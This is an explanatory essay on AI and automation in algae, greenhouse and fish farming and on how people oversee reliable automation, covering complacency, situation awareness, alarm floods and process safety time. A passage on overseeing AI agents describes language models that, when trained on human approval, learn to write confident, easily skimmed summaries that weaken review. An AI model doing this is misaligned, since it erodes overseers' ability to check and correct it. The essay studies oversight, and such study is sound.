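Most farmed algae have so far grown in open ponds. Greulich, Tran and Kaldenhoff, in *Harnessing microalgae*, write that ponds are cheap to run but prone to contamination, with yields that vary with the weather. A closed photobioreactor, typically a set of transparent tubes or panels, keeps most contaminants out and lets the operator control temperature, light and flow much more precisely. It costs more, especially in northern Europe, where farms must also pay for artificial light.

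In terms of Ashby's law, a closed reactor reduces the number of disturbances and gives the operator more responses than a pond, where the operator can't do much about a hot day or a cold night. But a closed reactor depends more on its equipment. A thin panel in the sun heats up much faster than a pond, so it may need a working cooling system to keep the algae alive.

### What AI has done with algae

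Much of the published work is simulation. Zocco and colleagues trained eight reinforcement-learning controllers to set the light intensity for a simulated culture, and all eight increased the amount of CO₂ it absorbed. The culture followed the growth model above, so the simulation included no grazing animals, faulty sensors or broken pumps.

Fraunhofer IGB tested how well AI predicts the growth of real algae by comparing a machine-learning model with a conventional growth model on outdoor cultures. The machine-learning model's predictions had an 88% correlation with actual growth, and the conventional model's had 82%. The institute plans to combine the two because the conventional model makes more biological sense. In its example of better harvest timing, an unharvested culture formed 1.2 g/L of algae in 12 days, and a schedule improved with the institute's model produced 1.77 g/L more. This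 doesn't show how much the model improves on a simple harvesting rule, because algae shade each other and almost any sensible schedule would beat not harvesting.

In the laboratory, AI has mostly helped researchers find better conditions for growing algae. *Recent Advances in the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Microalgal Cultivation* describes how a search algorithm found a growth medium that raised the yield of an omega-3 fatty acid by 23%. Another model recommended a temperature, nutrient ratio and day length for growing *Chlorella*. Once researchers know the right conditions, an ordinary controller can maintain them.

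The best outdoor result also came from using AI in design. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Bioprocess Design to Achieve Record Algal Productivity*, Yuan and Long (2022) used one learned model to predict how light penetrates a culture and another to predict growth. Together, the models predicted that growth would peak at an optical density of about 2.3. Yuan and Long then designed a process that harvests repeatedly to stay near that density, and it produced 43.3 grams per square metre per day in an outdoor pond system. Genetic engineering also contributed, because they had modified the cells to clump together and sink, which made frequent harvesting cheap. Once AI has found the target density, conventional control can keep the culture near it.

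Commercial farms have published much less about AI, and they can automate a lot without it. *How Automation Improves Microalgae Production In Vertical Photobioreactors* (Potasnyik, Potashnik and Mamayenko, 2026) describes a stacked system that runs on Siemens LOGO! modules, which are small programmable controllers for simple jobs. The modules regulate pH, temperature, lighting, CO₂ and mixing air separately on each level. Automation also covers water purification, nutrient dosing, filling, harvesting, cleaning and drying, and none of this automation needs a learned model.

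Fraunhofer IGB's *Microalgae as a sustainable energy source* describes outdoor algae reactors that ran on a standard Siemens industrial controller more than a decade ago. But the institute writes in its machine-learning work that nobody has established a robust, proven system for fully automatic control of its kind of reactor. Simple controllers can hold the pH and temperature steady, but they have no information about how fast the algae should be growing or what is inside the cells. AI may help with those problems, though better sensors might solve some of them too.

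### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

The evidence from greenhouses is much better, because Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has tested AI on real crops. In a modern greenhouse, the grower chooses setpoints, and a climate computer uses conventional control to run the heating, vents, screens and lamps. In Wageningen's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, international teams wrote algorithms to choose the setpoints instead. Each team controlled its own 96 m² compartment remotely, and the climate computer still ran the equipment.

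In the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in 2018, five teams competed for four months to grow cucumbers, while Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment by hand. Half of a team's score depended on net profit, a fifth on sustainability, and the rest on a jury's opinion of the algorithm. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*, report that only one team, Microsoft's Sonoma, outperformed the growers, producing 6% more top-grade cucumbers and making 17% more profit.

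Sonoma achieved this by using a lot of artificial light. The growers used less at the start to prepare the plants for autumn. They had the fewest aborted fruits, and their crop used light most efficiently for most of the season. Another team, The Croperators, pruned in a way that left the plants unable to feed all their fruit, so about 30% of the fruits aborted.

Greenhouse Grower's *Why an Autonomous Greenhouse from Microsoft is a Winner* reports that Sonoma also had help from Xiuming Hao, a greenhouse expert at Canada's agriculture department, who checked the data and webcam images every day and suggested changes to the settings. So an AI and an expert working together beat growers who had no AI, but the trial didn't test whether the AI could have won alone. Greenhouse workers also pruned the plants, following weekly instructions from the teams, and measured the harvest.

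The second edition was longer and harder. The teams grew cherry tomatoes from December 2019 to May 2020, and the price depended on the sweetness of the fruit as well as the season. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that all five teams made more profit than the growers. The winner made €6.86 per square metre, compared with €3.10 for the growers.

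The growers had one of the highest yields of the six, but they lost because they spent more on energy and labour, and their fruit was mostly less sweet and sold for less. Shortly before the end, they doubled the number of stems, which increased the harvest but reduced the profit because every stem added to the labour bill. The organisers had announced all the prices and costs in advance, so the teams could tune their algorithms to the exact formula that would decide the winner, whereas a commercial grower has to guess future prices.

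Each strategy also had only one compartment, so luck may have affected the ranking. If all six had been equally good, the growers would still have had a one-in-six chance of finishing last. The teams' systems combined experts' rules with prediction and control algorithms rather than relying on machine learning alone. Staff still trained, pruned and picked the plants, and measured their growth by hand every week.

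The third edition, in 2022, aimed to grow lettuce fully autonomously. It began with an online round in a simulator, which had 46 entrants according to *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025), a paper from a team that finished second in that round. Five teams then controlled real greenhouses for two crop cycles, and could refine their algorithms between cycles. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the algorithms chose the climate and decided when to move the plants further apart, from 92 heads per square metre at the start to as few as 15. Wageningen's staff still decided on irrigation and nutrients, and experts checked for pests and diseases every week.

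The value of AI for growing lettuce depends largely on how accurately it can measure the crop from camera images. Petropoulou and colleagues estimated the weight of a lettuce from such images with an average error of 22 grams. Lettuces had to average at least 250 grams to sell for €0.50 a head, and those between 220 and 250 grams sold for €0.40. The average error was nearly three-quarters of the width of that lower price band.

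The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, came closest to leaving the algorithms on their own. Six teams grew dwarf tomatoes, which need little handling and are harvested all at once. From mid-September the teams could no longer access their software, and the algorithms made all the routine decisions until the harvest, about two months later. This edition had no human growers for comparison, because the reference compartment ran on an algorithm written by Wageningen's researchers.

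All six algorithms made a profit. In *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that the winner's yield would be 45 kg per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in a lit commercial greenhouse. But they extrapolated from a single autumn crop, and the yield was high mainly because dwarf plants can stand much closer together. A human grower with the same plants might have done just as well.

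The mistakes are at least as informative as the yields:

- All the algorithms harvested between 5 and 11 days too late. An earlier harvest would have raised the winner's profit by 17% and the runner-up's by 50%. The camera looked down from above and could not see much of the lower fruit. Some teams may also have waited on purpose, because the scoring punished an early harvest more than a late one.
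- One algorithm stopped watering its plants altogether. It based irrigation on a scale under some of the pots, and a change in the number of pots on the scale confused it. The organisers allowed the team to intervene.
- Two teams overrode their algorithms' harvest dates. One no longer trusted its camera system to judge the colour of the fruit. The other was worried about whiteflies, which its algorithm had no information about.

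The software ran for more than two months without a crash and handled late data and lost sensor connections. People still moved and harvested the plants, repaired equipment, looked for pests and regularly inspected the greenhouse. Maree and colleagues write that a fully autonomous greenhouse would have to include these checks in its control system.

### Commercial greenhouses

Some trials outside the Challenge have reported even larger gains. *iGrow* (2021) describes a tomato pilot in which AI raised the yield by 10.15% and net profit by 92.70% compared with planting experts. Profit can rise much faster than yield when margins are thin. If a greenhouse normally keeps €11 of every €100 it earns, selling 10% more tomatoes at the same total cost would almost double its profit. With such a thin margin, a small mistake by the AI could also wipe out the profit.

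Holmes (2026), in *Can computers grow better crops?*, reports that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use a platform from Hexafarms, a Berlin company that combines sensors with machine learning to help growers adjust conditions. These figures come from the company and don't show how many growers let the software change setpoints by itself.

Lettuce farms are the closest to running without people. Maree and colleagues describe almost unmanned lettuce production as ready for commercial use. But much of this automation comes from conveyor belts and cutting machines. Petropoulou and colleagues noted in 2023 that commercial farms still spaced and harvested lettuce on fixed schedules.

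Tomatoes are harder to automate because someone has to prune and pick them. *Small-statured tomato plants for automating greenhouse production* suggests growing short plants in gutters that move to the workers or robots, and concludes that autonomous cultivation "may be achievable". This applies Kletz's advice to simplify an industrial plant before adding equipment, but the grower simplifies the crop.

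The Wageningen papers give a shortage of skilled growers as a main reason for this research. The results suggest that one experienced grower could probably oversee many more greenhouses if software chose the setpoints. But the Challenge did not show that a greenhouse can run without that grower, who would still have to notice pests, blocked drippers and algorithms that have stopped watering.

### How quickly things go wrong

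How urgently a farm needs automation depends on how long the stock can survive a problem. Two examples with round numbers show how much this varies.

Grazers are tiny animals that get into algae cultures and eat them. Suppose that a technician with a microscope can detect them at 1 per millilitre, that 10 per millilitre will ruin the culture, and that they double every 12 hours. Growing from 1 to 10 per millilitre takes log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings, or about 40 hours. In the worst case, they reach the detectable level just after a daily check, so the technician finds 4 per millilitre at the next one and has 16 hours left to treat the culture or harvest it early. A person can manage this without AI, provided that someone also checks at weekends, because the roughly 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning would be long enough for grazers to ruin the culture.

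Fish in a crowded tank have far less time. Suppose each cubic metre of water holds 80 kg of salmon, and each kilogram of fish uses 300 mg of oxygen an hour. The fish in each cubic metre then use 24 grams an hour, or 0.4 mg per litre every minute. If the oxygen supply fails when the water contains 9 mg per litre, the level will fall to 4 mg, low enough to endanger the fish, in about 12 minutes. With 10 kg of fish per cubic metre, the same drop would take 100 minutes.

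Twelve minutes may be too short for an operator who is asleep or at the other end of the site, so a dense fish farm needs an automatic response. One rule is enough: when a probe measures oxygen below a fixed limit, an alarm sounds and a valve opens to an emergency supply. A valve that electricity holds shut will also open when the power fails. The emergency response doesn't need a learned model, though one might give earlier warning that a pump is wearing out.

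Losses tend to involve failed equipment. In December 2018, a windstorm cut the power to the Minter Creek salmon hatchery in Washington State, and the backup generator failed. Without pumps to supply fresh water, about 6.2 million young salmon died, according to the state's Department of Fish and Wildlife. In November 2023, Sustainable Blue, a land-based salmon farm in Nova Scotia, lost about 100,000 fish after a fault in the equipment that removes CO₂ from the water. Better setpoints would not have saved the fish in either case, but a second backup generator or a spare CO₂ system might have.

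### Why a farm can't simply shut down

When something goes wrong at the heated tank, the safety system closes the steam valve and the tank can be safely left alone, but a farm can't be shut down and left this way. Fish keep using oxygen and producing CO₂ after the pumps stop. Algae sink when mixing stops, and in the dark they use up oxygen instead of producing it. A greenhouse with closed vents can overheat on a sunny day.

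Operators may have little time to act if a closed algae reactor loses its cooling in full sun. A panel 5 cm thick holds 50 kg of water per square metre. If it absorbs 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, the water would warm by more than 8 °C in the first hour without cooling, though heat lost to the air would reduce this. A trip meant to protect the culture could kill it by cutting power to the whole reactor, including the cooling.

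Some parts of a farm can stop safely. If an algae farm stops harvesting, dilution stops and the culture grows denser until it shades itself. Salmon can go without food for days, and they use less oxygen when they aren't digesting. An emergency system for living stock should therefore stop the feeding and harvesting but keep the air, mixing and cooling running, with backup power. This is harder to build than an automatic shutdown, because the farm stays safe only if that equipment keeps working.

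The same applies when the AI fails. In the 2024 Challenge, some algorithms sent the climate computer setpoints for several days ahead, so the greenhouse would keep running if the connection dropped. This is a good precaution for a crop that changes slowly. It would not have helped with the algorithm that stopped watering, because the connection was fine and the climate computer was following the algorithm's instructions. A fixed rule setting a minimum amount of water each day would have kept the plants alive until someone noticed.

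## Why do people monitor reliable automation badly?

People watching an AI that rarely fails have little reason to look closely and get little practice at recognising a failure. In experiments, people in this position tend to check the automation too little, lose track of what it is doing and cope worse when it goes wrong. But most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks for a few hours. There is much less evidence from trained plant operators, and some of it suggests the opposite.

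### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists described the problem long before anyone put a learned model in charge of a plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems instead of removing them. The part of the argument about monitoring goes roughly like this:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can.
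2. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and step in when it fails.
3. People cannot watch for rare faults for long, so the plant needs automatic alarms. Someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working.
4. The owner installed the automation because it makes better decisions than the operator. It also makes them faster and considers more variables, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable.
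5. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting or rejecting them.

Bainbridge concluded that an operator monitoring automation has "an impossible task". Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and an operator who has only been watching has less feel for the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that feel.

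The fifth step is the weakest because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An operator who could not have calculated that 57 °C is the cheapest setpoint for the heated tank can still see whether the product passes its quality test. Likewise, the ENEOS operators can see whether the tower's liquid level is steady without understanding the policy that moves the valves. The step is more convincing when the harm takes months to appear or nobody measures it, such as when a setpoint saves steam but slowly corrodes the vessel.

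Good control can also hide a fault. Suppose scale builds up inside the tank's steam jacket and slows the flow of heat. The PID loop opens the steam valve a little further each week, and the display keeps showing 60 °C. An operator who watches only the temperature will notice nothing until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to cool. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to also look for unusual movements and to fail in an obvious way. Making operators keep a log is less dependable, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

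### Attention during a long watch

The claim that people can't watch for rare faults goes back to research for Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1940s. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and later researchers have also found it in industrial process control and semi-automated train driving.

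Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than the clock result supports, because a person can still be a useful monitor after a 10% decline in performance. Mackworth also found that an interruption, such as a telephone call, could temporarily restore performance.

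Control room operators are often interrupted and seldom watch a single dial, so the vigilance decrement probably matters most on quiet night shifts when the AI does nearly everything. During a busy shift, other work competing for the operator's attention may be a bigger problem.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for it with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any faults it detected. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

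For half of the participants, the software was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block.

After the fourth block, participants whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software had constant reliability still caught far fewer. The groups had performed equally well when they did the task by hand. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still performed worse than the other group.

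In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap in failure detection between automation with constant and varying reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes under automation. The gap disappeared when participants only had to monitor, and they then detected failures very efficiently with both kinds of automation.

Participants whose software had constant reliability did no better when it missed 7 faults in every block than when it missed 2. This suggests that complacency does not come only from trusting a good machine, because the worse software would then have kept people alert. The researchers proposed that people form an early opinion of how a machine behaves and stop revising it when nothing seems to change. The instructions may also have contributed by telling participants to focus on the two manual tasks.

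Even the better software left two faults for a person to catch every ten minutes, far more than anyone would tolerate from an AI in a plant. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance with automation more than 99% reliable, but they didn't test this.

Automation bias is a related problem in which people accept a machine's wrong recommendation. Suppose the main thermocouple at the tank reads 60 °C and the safety system's thermocouple reads 65 °C. A complacent operator doesn't look at the second reading, while a biased operator sees it but assumes that the AI must be right to leave the steam valve where it is. More frequent checks would help the complacent operator but wouldn't change the biased operator's mind.

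### Losing track of the plant

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley, the American engineer who developed the concept, and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice, until the system failed. Those who had left more of the work to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because participants were only receiving the information, no longer working through it.

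Later results were less clear-cut. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a test of many ways to divide a control task between a person and a computer.

In a study of 30 people, the automation failed several times. Participants recovered less well from these failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, but they had better situation awareness when the computer chose between the options.

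A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. More automation went with better results while the automation worked and worse results after it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who carried out the meta-analysis, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

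| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell every time. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large the effects were. The correlation could be −0.34 whether operators needed two extra seconds to recover or two extra minutes. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

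The trade-off looked much stronger in six studies comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is uncertain.

If that boundary is real, an AI adviser is already on the riskier side of it. Evonik's dashboard recommends an operating point, so the software selects an action even though the operator makes the final decision. A dashboard that only showed how steam use would change across the operating range would leave more of the thinking to the operator. Requiring approval therefore preserves the operator's authority but may do less for their understanding.

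### Do trained operators have the same problem?

Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts. The rest tested students or, in one case, Air Force staff who were new to the task. An experienced operator knows the process far better than a student after a short practice session, and might keep track of it even when a machine does most of the work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with varying degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation. The researchers did not find the expected change in workload or the expected decline in performance on the failure tasks.

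Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that didn't close, while the computer that guided the crews kept working. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the predicted pattern.

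For AI-managed plants, the most important point is which system failed. The experiment suggests that trained crews can use reliable automation to handle a fault in the plant without losing track of it. It doesn't show how well they would notice that the automation itself was wrong.

The meta-analysis also has weaknesses. It ranked the conditions within each study by whether their differences were statistically significant, and Jamieson and Skraaning question whether that method can support its conclusions. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which describes research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that novices can stand in for operators in studies of workload, which gives some support to experiments on students. That doesn't settle whether they can do so when the task is to recognise a bad decision, which depends more on knowing the plant. Wickens and colleagues themselves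 regard the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them. The person approves one request after another and gradually stops reading them closely. In the longer term, the person also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it.

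Language models add a feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't have to consider, because developers often train them on human approval. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident, training can reward the model for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next review even less careful.

How far this applies to a plant depends on how the owner trains the AI. A controller that learns from measured steam use and product quality gets the same feedback whether or not the operator is paying attention. A language-model agent that learns from which of its recommendations operators accepted would be much more exposed to their inattention.

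Mitchell and colleagues base their argument entirely on other people's research. Some of it is fairly close to industrial oversight. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents, for example, tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is more remote, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

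In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists with relevant expertise checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that gave them something specific to do, such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases.

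The workshops were about how to design the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. But they suggest that motivation matters, and Bainbridge had seen something similar at an automated plant, where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Faas and colleagues studied plant operators. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) gives reasons to expect AI to be harder to oversee than the automation in the older experiments. People have trouble understanding how an AI works and where its limits are, so they have trouble learning how to compensate for its weaknesses. An operator may spend months learning when a controller tends to make mistakes, but that knowledge can become outdated when an engineer retrains the controller. Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's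 offshore industry, presents Endsley's list to the industry in *Five AI paradoxes*.

### One error in 10,000 decisions

Suppose an AI makes a decision every 15 minutes, the pace at which the ENEOS operators used to adjust their valves, and one decision in 10,000 is wrong. It will make an error on average once every 2,500 hours, or 104 days of continuous operation. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year will see 7,200 decisions. If the errors are independent, the operator has a 49% chance of not seeing a single one that year.

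Good judgement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the operator recognises 90% of the wrong decisions and mistakes only 1% of the correct ones for errors. In 10,000 decisions, the operator will object about 101 times:

| | Number of decisions | Operator objects |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | 1 | 0.9 |
| The AI is right | 9,999 | 100 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of these objections is justified, so an operator who acted on all of them would reverse about 110 good decisions for each bad one. For even half of the objections to be right, the operator could object to only about one in 11,000 correct decisions. Operators who learn from this record will start to distrust their own objections, so experience with a reliable AI can itself cause automation bias.

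Real errors are unlikely to be evenly spread. If a sensor drifts or the feed changes, the AI may make 20 wrong decisions in a row. The operator then has 20 chances to notice, but at the same average error rate, the quiet periods between episodes are much longer. There would be one episode every 200,000 decisions, or about one every six years at one decision every 15 minutes. Tan and colleagues describe a particularly difficult case, in which automation becomes less reliable without any sign that its state has changed. Operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their other work.

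### Is it a mistake to check less?

An operator who rarely checks a reliable AI may be making sensible use of limited time. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers can't call people complacent without first working out how often an ideal monitor would check. Even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes miss a fault that happens while it is looking elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, d the chance that a check detects the error, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of checking. Checking pays if

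p × d × L > c

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes of an operator's time, worth €5. With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 90%, the check is worth making only if it could prevent a loss of more than about €56,000. A few hours of wasted steam at the tank would cost far less, but a wrecked compressor might cost more. The operator should therefore accept most setpoint changes without a check and look closely at the few that could do serious damage.

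Checking everything can even make matters worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance fell when people had a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

This defence works only if the operator has a good estimate of p. An AI's record in normal operation is weak evidence of its error rate during a disturbance unlike any in its training, which is when a check is most valuable. It is also hard to see why it would have been sensible for participants in the 1992 experiment to ignore software that missed 7 of 16 faults, unless they were following the instruction to put the other tasks first.

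### What helps

Giving the operator fewer competing tasks had the clearest effect in the laboratory, where it eliminated the difference between constant and variable reliability. A plant that did this would have to pay someone mainly to watch the AI, and that person might suffer from the vigilance decrement on a long shift. Reducing operators' tasks also conflicts with Honeywell's aim of having each operator cover more of the plant, which would move operators closer to the conditions in which the participants became complacent.

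Varying the software's reliability raised detection above 80%, but no owner would make an AI less reliable on purpose. Alternating between the AI and manual control is a more practical way to add variety. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people switch between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Whether this keeps people attentive and how well it preserves their skill over months or years are separate questions.

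Training can help if it includes failures of the automation. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced such failures in training checked the automation's diagnoses more thoroughly, but weren't significantly less likely to follow a wrong one. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so the problem may be smaller for operators who have had it.

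Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If 1% of decisions contained a planted error, the operator in the example above would see about 101 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of one. Nearly half of the operator's objections would be justified, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before. The owner could also measure how many errors each operator catches, and respond to a decline with a break or more training.

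Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling operators right after each planted error that it was a test might reduce this problem. The planted errors must also not affect the valves, which is easy to ensure when the AI only gives advice but harder when it acts directly. In that case, the owner could run the tests on a simulator, although operators may pay more attention there than on an ordinary night shift.

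Better displays have had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. They couldn't replicate the benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent would do. Bainbridge made the more demanding proposal that, if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method would run the plant more efficiently.

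## Can an operator notice a fault and act in time?

An operator who is watching closely can still act too late. Some faults do harm within seconds, too fast for anyone to stop them by hand. Others take weeks, which is plenty of time if somebody notices. For the faults in between, a lot depends on how many alarms go off at once and whether the alarms still work when the AI itself fails.

### The time test

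Process safety time is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives essentially this definition, which comes from the international standard IEC 61508. An operator can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < process safety time

Suppose the steam valve on the heated tank sticks fully open, and that harm begins when the water boils at 100 °C. The water was at 60 °C with the valve 40% open, and each extra percentage point of opening adds 1 °C, so the temperature now rises toward 120 °C. If the tank holds as much water as flows through it in 30 minutes, the temperature in °C after t minutes is 120 − 60e^(−t/30). A tank a tenth of that size heats up ten times as fast.

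| Time after the valve sticks | Large tank | Small tank |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 75 °C | 8.6 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Safety system trips at 90 °C | 20.8 minutes | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| Water boils at 100 °C | 33 minutes | 3 minutes 18 seconds |

Suppose the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to work out that the valve has stuck, one to decide what to do, and four to have a colleague walk to the tank and close a hand valve. At the large tank, the steam stops 19.6 minutes after the fault began, about a minute before the trip. At the small tank, the same response comes more than eight minutes after the water would have boiled without a safety system.

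At the large tank, a quarter of the time available to act passes before the alarm sounds. An alarm set at 65 °C would sound six minutes earlier, but it would also go off during harmless disturbances, and operators would learn to ignore it.

A response that finishes just in time also leaves little margin for delay. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time, and suggests that this figure is simply a judgement about how cautious to be. Under the same rule, the operator at the large tank would have 16.5 minutes, and the response would be too slow.

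The definition has a practical weakness because it measures time from the start of the fault, when nobody may be able to see it yet. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee behind IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for safety systems, calls the definition only partly helpful for working out how fast equipment must respond. The committee was drafting a separate term, maximum equipment response time.

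### Seconds, minutes and days

Only an automatic device can deal with a fault that does harm in ten seconds, because even getting the operator's attention takes too long. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, report that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take control. A control room differs from a car, but a plant operator may also have to work out which of several hundred pieces of equipment is at fault.

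When an operator has a few minutes, whether they can act in time depends on how much thinking the response requires. At the small tank, the operator has 2 minutes 26 seconds between the alarm and boiling. That is too short for a diagnosis, but it might be enough if the written procedure for that alarm is to close a second steam valve from the console, whatever the cause. If the response never requires judgement, however, a simple device could do it faster and more reliably. Operators are most useful when the right response depends on the cause and they have enough time to find it.

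When a fault develops over days, the hard part is usually noticing it. The grazers in an algae culture leave a technician many hours to act, but only if someone has checked the culture under a microscope. In an industrial plant, a sensor may drift or a heater may slowly clog. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, writes that instruments and valves fail gradually more often than suddenly, and that staff often have ample time to correct gradual failures. That time helps only if someone is checking. A good controller can hide a slow fault, as with the scale in the tank's steam jacket, and an AI that adjusts several variables at once may hide it for longer. Scheduled checks, such as comparing steam use with last month's, suit these faults better than waiting for an alarm.

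### Alarm floods

Most alarms sound when a single measurement crosses a threshold, so one fault can set off dozens of them. If a pump stops, for example, the flow falls, the tank downstream runs low, the tank upstream fills, and temperatures change in both.

The industry's usual alarm limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes and defines a flood as more than ten in ten minutes. EEMUA 191 considers up to ten alarms manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset, and more than 100 definitely excessive.

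These limits are benchmarks based on experience, and a daily average can meet them even when the operator faces a flood of alarms. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and that average stays the same if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 happened during an alarm flood far beyond these limits. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve at the outlet of a distillation column then stayed shut while the control system indicated that it was open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

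Liquid kept entering the column but could not leave by its normal route. It reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and filled a drum meant to keep liquid out of the flare line. The line broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven. With two operators, each had to handle an alarm about every five seconds, or 125 in ten minutes. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and judge whether it matters. In ten minutes the operator gets through 20 and leaves 105 waiting, which is more than 50 minutes of work. The operator would reach an important alarm near the end of that queue too late to act on it. Many of the alarms were also marked high priority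 although they were only informative, so sorting by priority would not have helped much.

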